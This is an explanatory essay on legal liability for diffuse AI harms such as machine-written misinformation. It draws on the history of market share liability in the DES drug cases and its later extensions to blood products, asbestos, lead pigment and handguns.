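# Liability for diffuse AI harms that cannot be traced to one model

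## Why some harms cannot be traced to one model

Liability for diffuse AI harms is the question of who must pay, if anyone, when many AI models contributed to a harm, or could have, and nobody can show which of them made the difference. A diffuse harm has many sources, many victims or both. Two prominent examples are synthetic misinformation, which is false text, images or audio that people make with AI, and job losses across an economy as employers adopt AI tools. Neither is much like the disputes courts usually hear, such as one driver hitting one pedestrian.

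Those ordinary disputes fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay the person harmed. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability law grew up around stable technologies, identifiable people and causal chains that a court can follow. Tran sorts risks by their complexity and by how long a response takes. Private insurers cope well with simple risks whose victims and losses are easy to identify. Complex harms that build up slowly, such as environmental damage, still exceed what insurance markets can absorb, and many AI harms look more like these.

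### What a plaintiff has to prove

Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Plaintiffs would have another route if software counted as a product, but state courts have not clearly settled whether it does. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm and was closely enough connected to it, and that the law awards damages for that kind of harm. When Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained mock jurors to apply these rules in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, they expressed the requirement of a close enough connection as whether the harm was foreseeable.

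Traditional tort law, according to Madden and Holian's *Defendant Indeterminacy*, requires proof that a particular defendant's conduct caused the injury. The standard of proof is the "preponderance of the evidence", so the plaintiff must show that this is more likely than not.

The duty requirement in negligence law already excludes many claims. Everyone has a general duty not to carelessly injure other people or their property, but the duty to avoid causing purely economic or emotional loss is much narrower. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer. Existing negligence doctrine gives that customer no claim against the developer. This limit matters for misinformation and job loss, where the harm is seldom physical.

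Courts usually decide causation with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Ramakrishnan points out that the careless part of that conduct must have caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a round of safety tests and its model later gives someone dangerous advice. The plaintiff must show not only that the model gave the advice, but also that the missing tests would have led the developer to hold the model back or fix it.

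Lawyers who deal with toxic substances further divide causation into general and specific. General causation means that this kind of thing can cause this kind of harm. Specific causation means that this defendant's conduct caused this plaintiff's harm. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues stress in *Differential Etiology* that a plaintiff needs both. The evidence for general causation comes from studies of groups. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, gives the example of smoking. In the 1950s Doll and Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. Green and colleagues add that epidemiology cannot decide an individual's case from such figures, though courts have long let litigants argue from them.

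If smokers die of lung cancer at ten times the usual rate, then on the simplest reading about nine in ten of those deaths would not otherwise have happened, and any one of them is more likely than not due to smoking. If an exposure raises a rate by only half, it accounts for one case in three. Every plaintiff then falls short of the more-likely-than-not standard, including the third who were harmed by the exposure. An article that shifts opinion slightly is far more likely to resemble the weak exposure than smoking.

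Strong evidence that a type of product causes harm does not show which company made the one that injured a particular person. The first rulings that divided damages by market share concerned the drug DES. Women whose mothers had taken it could point to studies linking it to rare cancers, but few could name the company that had made their mothers' pills. Similarly, a person may be able to show that machine-written falsehoods misled them, but not which developer's model wrote them.

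Judges have often relaxed the proof of causation where the ordinary rules would shut out a whole category of people with plausible claims, Ramakrishnan notes. In one federal appeal, Judge Guido Calabresi held that a jury may find causation if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain type of accident, and an accident of that type then happened. But this helps a plaintiff who already knows whom to sue. Exceptions for plaintiffs who do not know whom to sue have stayed narrow, largely because courts confined them to chemically identical products, as Madden and Holian explain.

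### Unknown source, mixed contribution, replaceable source

"Untraceable" covers three situations that are easy to confuse, and a remedy that works for one may be useless for another.

In an unknown source case, one member of a group caused the harm, but the evidence doesn't show which. The classic example is *Summers v. Tice*, a California case in which two hunters fired carelessly and the plaintiff could not prove whose shot hit him in the eye. Ramakrishnan gives an AI example in which a criminal carries out a cyberattack with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. If the criminal had used a developer's online service, its logs might have identified the model. With a downloaded copy, the victims will often struggle to show which model the attacker used. If five models are equally likely, each has a 20% chance of being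 the one used, so the victims lose against all five developers even though the attacker must have used one of their models.

In cases of mixed contribution, many sources each add part of one harm. Suppose a man reads thirty articles falsely claiming that his heart medicine is poisonous, stops taking it, and has a heart attack. Everyone agrees that three models wrote ten articles each, but it is hard to divide the injury among them, and the but-for test gives odd results. If it took all thirty articles to persuade him, each model's ten made the difference, so each model is a but-for cause of the whole heart attack. If twenty would have been enough, he would still have stopped his medicine without any one model's ten, so none of the three is a but-for cause. Green and colleagues mention a wording that avoids this absurd result, under which a cause must be a necessary link in a chain sufficient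 for the outcome. Any two models' articles form such a chain, and each model's ten are necessary to it, so all three models count as causes.

A source is replaceable if removing it would change little because others would do the same. Suppose model A writes 40,000 of the 100,000 false articles in circulation. If A refused, the people who wanted those articles would get 36,000 of them from other models, and the total would fall to 96,000. A's share of output is 40%, but its but-for contribution, the number of articles that would not exist without it, is 4,000.

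Suppose models B and C each wrote half of the other 60,000 articles, and another author would have written nine in ten of those too. Their but-for contributions are 3,000 articles each, which brings the total for all three models to 10,000. No single model is the but-for author of the remaining 90,000, yet if A, B and C had all refused and no fourth model was available, none of the articles would exist.

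Better evidence about authorship does not remove this difficulty. A watermark might help establish the 40,000 figure, but it could not establish the 36,000 figure, which is hypothetical and depends on what rival models would have agreed to write and how hard their users would have tried. If the replacement rate were one half, A's contribution would rise to 20,000.

Some AI companies state their tolerance for risk in terms of "marginal risk", meaning how far a new model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). This is a sensible question to ask about one release. But if every developer compares its new model with those already available, each can find that it adds little risk while the total keeps growing.

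Replaceability is probably a weak defense in court where a plaintiff can show that A wrote the article that misled her. That article was part of the chain of events that led to her injury, even if B might have written a substitute. The defense is stronger when nobody can match an article to a reader and the complaint concerns a total, such as the amount of falsehood in circulation or the number of jobs in an occupation. The natural measure of A's harm is then how different the total would have been without A, and the argument for A is that it would have been almost the same.

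### What a share can stand for

Proportional liability is any rule that makes a defendant pay for damage in proportion to its share of the cause or the risk. It works fairly well when the source of a harm is unknown, because the share can be the probability that the defendant caused it. Suppose 1,000 people each suffer $10,000 of damage from one of several models, and model A is the source in 40% of cases. If A's developer pays each victim $4,000, it pays $4 million, which equals the full damage to the 400 people A harmed. No individual payment matches the damage A caused that person, but the total is correct if the 40% figure is.

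With mixed contribution, a model's share can represent the part of the harm it caused. A model that wrote ten of thirty articles has a share of one third. Some articles may have been more persuasive than others, which would affect how each share is measured, but the shares would still add up to the whole harm.

When a source is replaceable, the shares of output also add up to the whole, but they no longer measure what each defendant's conduct changed. Suppose the 100,000 articles caused $10 million in damage. A's developer would pay $4 million if liability were divided by output, but $400,000 if it were based on but-for contribution, in which case all three developers together would pay $1 million. Knowing more about which model wrote which articles would not settle which sum is correct. Choosing the larger sum requires another justification, such as the principle that a developer should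 answer for its part in what a group did together.

A practical argument for that view is that making every developer pay by output gives each one a reason to refuse such requests, which shrinks the supply of ready substitutes. The argument is weaker if courts can reach only A's developer, because users then move to models whose makers are abroad or anonymous. A's developer pays $4 million, and the number of false articles readers see falls only from 100,000 to 96,000.

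### Who pays for the missing defendant

When a plaintiff proves that several defendants caused one indivisible injury, the liability rule determines how much she can collect from each. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, while under joint and several liability she can make any one of them pay the whole. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss in which the victim bears 1% of the fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. The victim gives up $1,000 for her own fault. Joint and several liability lets her collect the other $99,000 from the rich defendant alone. Under several liability, the rich defendant owes only $1,000, and she gets nothing more if the poor defendant has no money.

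So the choice of rule decides who bears the risk that a defendant is bankrupt, out of reach or impossible to find. Suppose the heart patient's damage is $90,000, the three developers are equally at fault, and one of them released its model under a pseudonym and has vanished. Under several liability, he collects $60,000 and bears the other $30,000 himself. Under joint and several liability, he can collect all $90,000 from either remaining developer. Those two may then dispute who covers the missing developer's share. Staniforth (1983), writing for the California Court of Appeal about an insolvent defendant, held that the solvent defendants should cover the shortfall in proportion to their own fault. Under that approach, each remaining developer would pay $45,000.

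American states differ on this so much that the American Law Institute (2000), whose restatements set out American common law, drafted separate tracks for different regimes. Kansas applies several liability, according to a January 2020 chart by the law firm White and Williams. In Iowa, defendants less than 50% at fault are not jointly and severally liable, and those 50% or more at fault are jointly and severally liable only for economic damages. A threshold like Iowa's would spare nearly every defendant in a diffuse case from joint and several liability, since no single defendant is likely to bear half the fault when a harm has many sources.

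The AI system itself can never appear in court as a party. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American participants, recruited online, to divide the fault in scenarios such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. About 36% of them put part of the blame on the system. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. Blame moved from the system to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases in which participants had blamed the system, depending on how one counts. Fault assigned to the victim reduces the award or, in some states, eliminates it. The researchers suggest a narrow exception that would make people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable.

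Those scenarios had a known system and a known user, however, so the remedy has limited reach. Joint and several liability determines how much a proven wrongdoer owes, so it does not help plaintiffs who cannot show that the defendant was a cause of the harm, such as the cyberattack victims with five suspects.

### Tracing down the chain and across it

Bengio and colleagues leave open whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. They write that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a specific design choice, especially since companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread among a model's developer, the firms that build applications on it, those who deploy the applications, and the users. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, similarly argues that the main challenge is "highly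 distributed causation" between human conduct and harm, and that talk of autonomous machines obscures it. A 2026 Colorado statute addresses part of the problem by dividing responsibility between developers and deployers according to relative fault in certain discrimination suits over automated decisions.

Harm is also hard to trace when models are interchangeable. A plaintiff might have complete records of how model A's developer tested it, who deployed it and what its users asked for, and still not know whether model A or model B produced the harmful message. Bengio and colleagues make a related point when they warn that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. The same failure could then come from any of several developers' models.

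They also observe that private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Ramakrishnan goes further, describing how the requirement to prove causation rewards developers for publishing a model's weights, which is the riskier form of release. A developer that offers its model through an online service can keep logs that may later help to prove a case against it, while publishing the weights leaves victims with much less evidence. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a court may find that choosing the riskier release without adequate reason was itself careless.

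## Market share liability: how courts divided damages among drug makers

In the California case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly shot at the same bird with identical guns and ammunition. Each was 50% likely to have fired the pellet that hit the plaintiff, just short of the "more likely than not" standard. The court therefore required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. Neither could, so the plaintiff could collect all his damages from either man.

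This rule, called alternative liability, makes each of a few wrongdoers prove that it did not cause the harm. Every defendant must have acted wrongfully toward the plaintiff, and one of them must have caused the injury. When the American Law Institute included the rule in its 1965 restatement, it noted that courts had applied the rule only where everyone who might be responsible was a defendant.

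A California case about a defective saber shows why all the defendants must be at fault before a court makes them prove their innocence. After the accident the saber got mixed up with others, and the injured man could not tell which of two companies had made it. The court refused to make the companies prove their innocence because only one of them had allegedly made a defective saber, and the other had done nothing wrong.

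### Why the hunters' rule did not fit DES

DES is a synthetic version of the hormone estrogen. American doctors prescribed it to prevent miscarriage from the 1940s until 1971, when researchers linked it to cancer in the daughters of women who took it. Nobody held a patent on the drug, every company used the same formula, and pharmacists often filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock. The cancer took at least 10 or 12 years to appear, and by then the records had often disappeared.

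Judith Sindell, who had suffered a malignant bladder tumor, sued 11 of the roughly 200 companies that had made DES. A trial court dismissed her case because she could not identify the company that made the pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court revived it by four votes to three in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980). Mosk's majority opinion first explained why three existing doctrines could not help her.

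The first was alternative liability. Only five companies remained in the appeal, and if all 200 makers counted equally, the chance that one of those five had made the pills was 2.5%, so the company responsible had probably escaped the suit. The companies also argued that the hunters' rule applies only when defendants know more than the plaintiff about what happened. Mosk rejected this because the hunters had known no more than their victim about whose shot hit him. Courts in Wisconsin and New York later disagreed and treated defendants' better access to evidence as part of the reason for the rule.

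Sindell's second theory was concerted action, under which people who join in a wrongful plan are each liable for what any of them does. If two drivers race on a public road and one hits somebody, the other can be liable too. A tacit understanding is enough, but Sindell had alleged only that the companies relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. Mosk regarded this as normal business. If it counted as a joint plan, almost any manufacturer would be liable for defects in its whole industry's products. The shared formula wasn't evidence of a plan either, because federal law required companies to use it.

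Sindell also relied on industry-wide liability, which a federal judge had suggested in a 1972 case about 13 children injured in 12 blasting cap explosions. The judge reasoned that the six defendants might have jointly controlled the risk, because they made up nearly the whole American industry, all left warnings off the caps, and had delegated some safety work to a trade association. DES had far more makers, and Sindell did not allege that they had delegated safety work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also set many of the standards that drug companies followed, so Mosk thought it unfair to make a company pay for harm from another's pills merely because both had followed those standards.

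### Counting pills instead of companies

Mosk measured each company's chance of having made the pills by its share of sales. Sindell's lawyers asserted that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had sold 90% of all DES. If that was right, suing them all would leave only a 10% chance that the company responsible was not among the defendants.

The result was market share liability, a rule that makes each maker of an interchangeable product pay in proportion to its sales. The plaintiff must first sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each maker can then avoid liability by proving that its product did not cause her injury, a defense called exculpation. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it did not make DES until after she was born. Any maker without such proof pays the percentage of the damages that matches its market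 share.

Mosk thought that careless companies, rather than an innocent woman, should bear the loss. The companies could insure against it and spread the cost among their customers, and having to pay would encourage them to make safer products. They had also sold a drug whose effects took so long to appear that the evidence was likely to be lost, even though they had not destroyed it themselves.

Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company could now owe damages even when it had very probably done nothing to the plaintiff. Companies were allowed to clear themselves, but most could no more disprove their involvement than the plaintiff could prove it. Richardson also thought the rule favored women who could not name a maker. A woman who could name one could recover only if that company was solvent and within the court's reach, while the others could choose defendants from the whole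 industry. The companies that California courts could reach would pay for those they could not. Richardson wanted the legislature to deal with the problem and mentioned one proposal for a compensation fund financed by a tax on manufacturers.

Mosk had not said how large a "substantial share" of the market had to be or who would pay the absent makers' portion of the damages, and the strength of some of these objections depended on the answers.

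### How California settled the details

Mosk (1985), in *Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons, Inc*, considered how large a market share had to be to count as substantial. Christine Murphy developed cancer at 23 and sued Squibb, which she said was the nation's second-largest seller of DES, with 10% of sales. Mosk held that 10% was not substantial because there was a 90% chance that another company had made the pills, so Murphy's market share claim failed.

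Justice Kaus dissented, arguing that the threshold made no sense under a rule that already limited each company to its own share. If Squibb owes 10% of the damages, it owes the same amount whether the plaintiff sues one company or fifty. In *Brown v. Superior Court*, Mosk (1988) replied that the threshold makes it less unjust to require companies to clear themselves. Kaus had the better argument, because a threshold matters when a few defendants might have to pay for everyone, and *Brown* ruled that out.

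*Brown* governed at least 69 lawsuits, and a typical complaint named 170 or more companies. The women argued that the defendants should be jointly and severally liable, so that a plaintiff could collect all her damages from any one company. Alternatively, they proposed increasing the defendants' shares until they totaled 100%. Mosk rejected both proposals because they would make companies pay for harm from pills that others had sold. Under *Brown*, each defendant is liable only for its own market share, and the plaintiff bears the loss for any maker that is bankrupt or missing.

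This greatly weakened Richardson's complaint that the reachable companies would pay the other companies' shares, and it also weakened the complaint about favored plaintiffs. After *Brown*, a woman who can name a solvent maker collects all her damages, while one who cannot name the maker collects only the shares of the companies she manages to sue.

Mosk also barred plaintiffs from using market shares to prove fraud. Fraud depends on what a particular company said and what it knew at the time, and sales figures are not evidence of either.

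### Wisconsin: dividing by fault

Callow (1984), in *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co.*, agreed that Wisconsin should give these women a remedy but doubted that anyone could work out the market shares fairly. Therese Collins's mother thought she remembered a white pill smaller than an aspirin. At least 120 companies had sold DES in the relevant strength during the two years in which she took it. Companies had entered and left the market, many had no records, and there seemed to be no accurate national totals. Callow thought a second trial just to determine market shares would waste the courts' time.

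Wisconsin adopted risk contribution, under which makers pay according to the risk each created. A plaintiff can sue a single company, but she must prove that her mother took DES, that DES caused her injury, that the company made or sold the type her mother took, and that it breached a legal duty in doing so. "Type" refers to features such as color, shape and size. If nobody remembers what the pills looked like, she can instead prove that the company sold DES for use in pregnancy. The company can avoid liability by proving that its pills could not have reached her mother because it sold them at a different time or place. If the records that might have cleared it no longer exist, the company bears the consequences.

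A sole defendant may have to pay all the damages, so it has a strong reason to bring other companies into the case. The jury then divides the damages among those that cannot clear themselves. It may consider any evidence of market share, as well as whether each company tested the drug, helped win FDA approval, warned of the dangers or kept selling after it should have known about them.

This approach can work even when sales records are poor, and it treats a company that ignored warnings differently from one that merely sold the same pill. But two juries could divide the damages among the same companies quite differently, and a small company that behaved badly could pay for much more harm than its pills caused. Wisconsin State Law Library's *Risk Contribution* (2014), a standard instruction for juries in negligence cases, now covers only suits begun before February 1, 2011.

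### Washington: equal shares until proved otherwise

The Washington Supreme Court adopted another version in *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories* (1984). It too rejected alternative liability, partly because a company that sold little DES would owe as much as one that sold a lot. Michigan's Supreme Court had recently let a group of women proceed on that theory, but they claimed to have sued every known maker whose DES was on sale in the relevant period.

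When sales records are missing, Washington courts start by assigning equal shares, adding up to 100%, to the companies that cannot clear themselves. As *George v. Parke-Davis*, a later Washington case, explains, a company that proves its actual market share pays that share instead. The companies that have not proved theirs pay the rest.

The default gives companies a reason to find their records. Suppose three companies each start with a third. A company with 10% of the market will want to prove it, which leaves 90% for the other two, or 45% each. If one of those has 25%, it will want to prove that too, which leaves 65% for the last company. The last company also gains by producing its records if its real share is below 65%. This may work against the plaintiff, since she recovers everything only if at least one company fails to prove its share.

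### New York: a national market and no way out

By 1989 nearly 500 DES cases were pending in New York, and the legislature had just given women a year to bring claims that were otherwise too old. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.*, the state's highest court chose a version of market share liability that it could apply to all of these cases. Discussing *Hymowitz* in a later DES case, Wachtler (1992) wrote that existing doctrines had given no relief to a woman who could not identify the drug's maker.

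New York used national market shares. California's courts had tried smaller areas before concluding that only national figures were workable, and some of the women suing in New York had mothers who took DES in other states. The pharmaceutical trade publication Pink Sheet reported that the court conceded national shares would probably not match the injuries each company had caused in New York. As in California, liability was several only, so no company's share increased to cover absent companies.

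The court then went further than the others by refusing to exculpate companies that had sold DES for use in pregnancy. In two of the cases before it, the plaintiffs' mothers remembered hard, round pills, but Upjohn had sold its version as a liquid-filled soft capsule. Rexall sold its DES only to Rexall stores, and some of the mothers had bought theirs elsewhere. The court kept both companies in the litigation. The majority reasoned that they were liable for the risk they had created for the public as a whole, and that a pill's distinctive look did not make selling it less blameworthy.

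Judge Mollen accepted national market shares but dissented from keeping Upjohn and Rexall in those two cases. Mollen argued that, under a basic principle of tort law, nobody has to pay for an injury they could not have caused. Mollen would have let companies clear themselves and made the rest jointly and severally liable, so that the women recovered their full damages. The majority replied that this would make liability a matter of luck, because a large company with a memorable pill could escape many cases, while a tiny one with an ordinary-looking pill might have to pay the full damages in every case.

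### One claim under each rule

Suppose a woman has damages of $1 million and sues three companies. Alder sold 40% of the DES on the market, Birch 25% and Cedar 10%. Companies that no longer exist sold the other 25%. The table uses the same shares for every state, and the Wisconsin figures are for a jury that considers only sales.

| Rule | Alder pays | Birch pays | Cedar pays | Plaintiff loses | Plaintiff loses if Cedar proves it did not make the pills |
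|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $400,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Washington, if all three prove their shares | $400,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| Wisconsin | $533,333 | $333,333 | $133,333 | $0 | $0 |
| New York | $400,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

In California, the three companies' combined 75% market share would probably count as substantial. Mosk set no figure, but the law review article he drew on suggested 75% to 80%.

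If Cedar clears itself there, the table leaves the other two shares unchanged, but it is unclear whether they should stay the same. Mosk defined the market as the DES that the plaintiff's mother might have taken, and the mother can't have taken Cedar's. Excluding Cedar's pills raises Alder's share to 40/90 and Birch's to 25/90. They would then pay about $444,000 and $278,000, and the plaintiff would fail to recover about $278,000 instead of $350,000.

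In Wisconsin, Alder and Birch would have to cover the whole $1 million between them if Cedar dropped out. A jury could also choose amounts far from those in the table, so Cedar might have to pay $300,000 despite its small share if it had kept selling DES after learning of the danger. In New York, Cedar pays $100,000 even if it can prove that it did not make the pills. Under Mollen's rule, Cedar would owe nothing if it proved this. If it could not, the plaintiff could demand the whole $1 million from Cedar, which would then have to seek contributions from the others.

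If Alder cannot prove its share in Washington, Birch still pays $250,000 and Cedar $100,000, but Alder pays the remaining $650,000 and the plaintiff recovers everything. Alder can reduce its payment to $400,000 by proving that the absent companies had 25% of the market, in which case the plaintiff loses $250,000.

California has no such default, so a jury would have to estimate Alder's share from whatever evidence it had. If it had none, the plaintiff would have proved only Birch's and Cedar's combined 35%, and she might fall below the threshold. In Wisconsin the jury could rely on the other evidence about Alder's conduct. Because New York uses one national market, the same figures can serve every case, so a gap in Alder's own records matters less if other sources cover its sales.

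### Does each maker pay for the harm it did?

The main argument for market share liability, as for proportional liability generally, is that errors in individual cases cancel out. Mosk quoted the example of a company that had sold a fifth of all DES. It would pay all the damages in about a fifth of the cases if every woman could identify the maker, and a fifth of the damages in every case if none could. The total would be about the same either way, though in practice this depends on several assumptions.

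One condition is that every company's product carries the same risk. DES nearly met this condition because it was fungible, meaning that the makers' products were so alike that they carried the same risk. If Cedar's pills had been twice as dangerous as the others, its 10% of sales would have caused about 18% of the injuries, so Cedar would have paid too little and every other company too much.

Courts also have to know each company's share of the right market. The DES companies objected that there were no figures for calculating market shares and that doctors had also prescribed the drug for other purposes. California assembled national figures only after years of litigation.

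Using national market shares can make a company pay too little if other states don't follow the same rule. Suppose a company sold only in New York, where it had 10% of the market, and New York accounted for a tenth of national sales and injuries. The company's national share is 1%, so it pays for 1% of the damage in New York after causing 10% of it. If every state used New York's rule, the company would also pay for 1% of the damage everywhere else, and its total payments would match the harm it caused. But most courts that had heard DES cases by 1984 still required women to name the maker, according to *Martin v. Abbott Laboratories*.

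The errors cancel out only over a large number of cases. In a single case, there is a 10% chance that Cedar caused the whole injury and a 90% chance that it caused none of it, but it pays $100,000 either way. If ten women sue, there is still about a 35% chance that Cedar pays all of them without having harmed any. With 500 women, roughly the number of cases pending in New York, Cedar would have harmed 50 on average, and there is about a 95% chance that the true number would be between 37 and 63. Its payments would then be fairly close to the harm it did, provided that the women's damages were similar.

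How much a maker pays in total also depends on whether it can clear itself by proving that a woman's mother did not take its pill. Suppose that 1,000 women each have damages of $1 million, and that Cedar harmed 100 of them. Cedar's pill was a red capsule unlike any other, and half of the mothers remember what they took. Fifty women can therefore identify Cedar and collect $50 million from it, while another 450 know that their mothers took a different maker's pill. If Cedar can clear itself against those 450, it pays a tenth of the damages of the 500 women whose mothers don't remember, which is another $50 million. Its total is then $100 million, equal to the harm it did. Under New York's rule, Cedar also has to pay a tenth of the damages of the 450 women it can prove it did not harm, which adds $45 million and brings its total to $145 million.

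New York's rule works better when evidence can clear a company but can't identify it as the maker. Suppose Cedar sold its pills only through its own stores, which also stocked other brands. Proof that a woman's mother shopped elsewhere would clear Cedar, but proof that she shopped at a Cedar store wouldn't show whose pills she took. If Cedar clears itself against 450 women and nobody identifies it, it pays a tenth of the other 550 women's damages, or $55 million, although it caused $100 million of harm. Without exculpation, it would pay the full $100 million. The majority's description of exculpation as a windfall fits this example, while Mollen's position fits the red capsule example better.

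Finally, the argument assumes that every company was at fault. If Birch had given doctors a proper warning and the others had not, a quarter of the pills would have come from a company that had done nothing wrong. The plaintiff should then not collect Birch's $250,000 from anyone, because there is a 25% chance that no wrongdoer caused her injury.

Fault can also change over time, because a company selling DES in 1970 had more reason to know of the danger than one selling it in 1947. In California, Mosk held that drug makers are liable for failing to warn of a danger only if they knew about it, or science could have revealed it, when they sold the drug. Therefore, even if two companies with equal sales sold the same number of harmful pills, it might be right for the earlier seller to pay for fewer of them.

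## Where American courts extended market share liability and where they refused

The DES cases made market share liability well known, but few American courts adopted it. In *Gibson v. American Cyanamid Co* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin counted five states that had accepted some version of it for DES (California, Washington, Wisconsin, New York and Florida) and five that had refused (Ohio, Rhode Island, Illinois, Iowa and Missouri). The court also quoted the legal scholar Donald Gifford, who had found "virtually universal rejection" of the theory for other products in the 25 years after *Sindell*.

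### States that refused DES claims

Sandra Smith was diagnosed with vaginal cancer in 1978 and had surgery in Chicago. Her mother had taken pills from a clinic that stocked drugs by number. "Tab 98" was a 25-milligram DES tablet, but the clinic's records did not show who had made it. The doctor and the pharmacy's buyer had both died. An Eli Lilly employee stated that 81 companies had sold tablets of that strength in 1952 and 1953. Smith sued 138 drug companies, but 63 of those 81 were not among them. Most of the defendants dropped out early, 12 more proved they could not have supplied her mother, and eight remained.

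The Illinois Supreme Court rejected the plaintiff's market share claim in *Smith v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1990), largely because it doubted that anyone could calculate each company's share. Other courts had adopted the rule before hearing any evidence about sales, but the Illinois judges could see what had happened when California's trial courts tried to apply it. A Los Angeles judge had spent more than four weeks on the market for the drug DES and concluded that the figures needed to calculate shares did not exist. Smith blamed uncooperative companies, but the judge had thanked them for their cooperation, according to the transcripts. The Illinois court expected the rule to produce arbitrary awards and high legal costs.

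It also objected that the company responsible was probably not in the case. This is a weaker reason for rejecting every version of the rule, because in California the plaintiff bears the absent companies' shares, not the other defendants. The objection is stronger against Washington's version, which the lower Illinois court had chosen. Two of Smith's remaining defendants, Boyle and Massengill, were small companies, and they pointed out that under that version a small company without sales records could owe half the damages or more.

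Iowa's Supreme Court rejected market share liability on principle in *Mulcahy v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1986). It saw the rule as a court-made insurance scheme that charged companies for injuries they might not have caused, and thought only a legislature should create one. In *Zafft v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1984), Missouri's Supreme Court worried that companies would have no reason to make safer drugs if they faced liability however careful they were. That goes too far, since a company that tested its drug and gave proper warnings would not be at fault. But a company that is at fault gains little under the rule by making its product somewhat safer, because it still pays according to how much it sells. Ohio's Supreme Court also rejected market share liability in *Sutowski v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1998), keeping the ordinary requirement that a plaintiff show whose product injured her.

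A simple count of rulings probably overstates how hostile judges were to market share liability. Many of the refusals came from federal courts, which have to apply state law in these cases. Most of them declined to make such a large change unless the state's highest court had signaled that it would.

### How alike the products had to be

Hawaii's Supreme Court extended market share liability beyond DES in *Smith v. Cutter Biological* (1991). The plaintiff, who had hemophilia, contracted HIV from a clotting product made from donated blood plasma, but he could not tell which company's product had infected him. The companies argued that their products were not alike because each company had its own donors and process. The court allowed the claim anyway, since a patient could use any of the brands, and it limited each company's liability to its share of the national market.

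That is a looser idea of "alike" than the one that made DES a good fit, since some companies' batches could have carried the virus more often than others'. A federal court in Illinois refused a market share claim in 1988, and a federal court applying Idaho law refused a similar one over a blood-clotting agent in 1994.

Asbestos cases show more exactly where courts drew the line. In *Wheeler v. Raybestos-Manhattan* (1992), a California appeals court let a claim go forward over brake pads that all contained the same type of asbestos fiber, in amounts between 40% and 60% of their weight. In *Black v. Abex Corp.* (1999), North Dakota's Supreme Court refused a claim over brakes and similar parts whose asbestos content ranged from 7% to 75%. If risk rises in proportion to asbestos content, the most dangerous product was 1.5 times as dangerous as the least dangerous in the California case, and nearly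 11 times in the North Dakota case.

Most asbestos plaintiffs had worked around a much wider mix of products, from insulation to cement, and courts usually refused to apply market share liability to their claims. The Ohio Supreme Court refused in 1987, as the Illinois Supreme Court recounts. The products contained different amounts of asbestos, so sales were a poor measure of risk, and the plaintiff could not recover from the largest supplier, Johns-Manville.

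Plaintiffs could lose even when the manufacturers' products were similar. In *Shackil v. Lederle Laboratories* (1989), a family blamed a vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus for a child's severe mental disability, but could not identify who had made the dose. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to apply market share liability because it feared that doing so would threaten the supply of vaccines. Only one company still made the vaccine, and Congress had already set up a compensation program for children injured by vaccines. Two years earlier, a federal court in California had accepted market share liability for the same kind of vaccine because the plaintiff alleged that the whole industry had manufactured it defectively.

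Courts in Pennsylvania and New York had several reasons to refuse market share liability for lead pigment. In *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court noted that someone could have painted the house at any time in more than a century, during which companies entered and left the market. The pigments also differed in their chemistry and in how much lead the body would absorb from them. A New York appeals court refused in *Brenner v. American Cyanamid* (1999) for similar reasons, adding that the pigment companies did not control how others mixed the paint and that lead poisoning can come from many sources.

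### Handguns: same market, different conduct

In November 1994 a friend shot 16-year-old Stephen Fox in Queens, New York. A bullet remained in his brain, and he was left with severe permanent disabilities. Police found a .25 caliber cartridge case but never found the gun. The friend had apparently bought it from a man who was selling guns out of a car trunk and said it came from "the south". Fox, his mother and the relatives of six people killed in other shootings sued 25 handgun makers. They argued that the makers had oversupplied states where gun laws were weak, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals in states like New York.

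In *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, the federal trial judge upheld the jury's verdict (Weinstein, 1999). After a four-week trial, the jury had found 15 of the 25 handgun makers negligent and decided that nine of those 15 had helped cause at least one of the shootings. It awarded damages only to Fox ($3.95 million) and his mother ($50,000). Three makers had to pay, each according to its share of the national handgun market. American Arms owed about $9,000 (0.23%), Beretta about $241,000 (6.03%), and Taurus about $272,000 (6.80%). These shares total about 13%, so the Foxes would not have recovered the other 87% even if the verdict had stood.

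The shares also came from the wrong market. Police knew that the gun fired .25 caliber ammunition, so each maker's share of .25 caliber handguns would have been better evidence of who made the gun than its share of all handguns.

The makers appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether gun makers owed these victims a duty of care in how they marketed and distributed handguns, and whether a court could divide liability by market share. The state court answered no to both questions in *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001).

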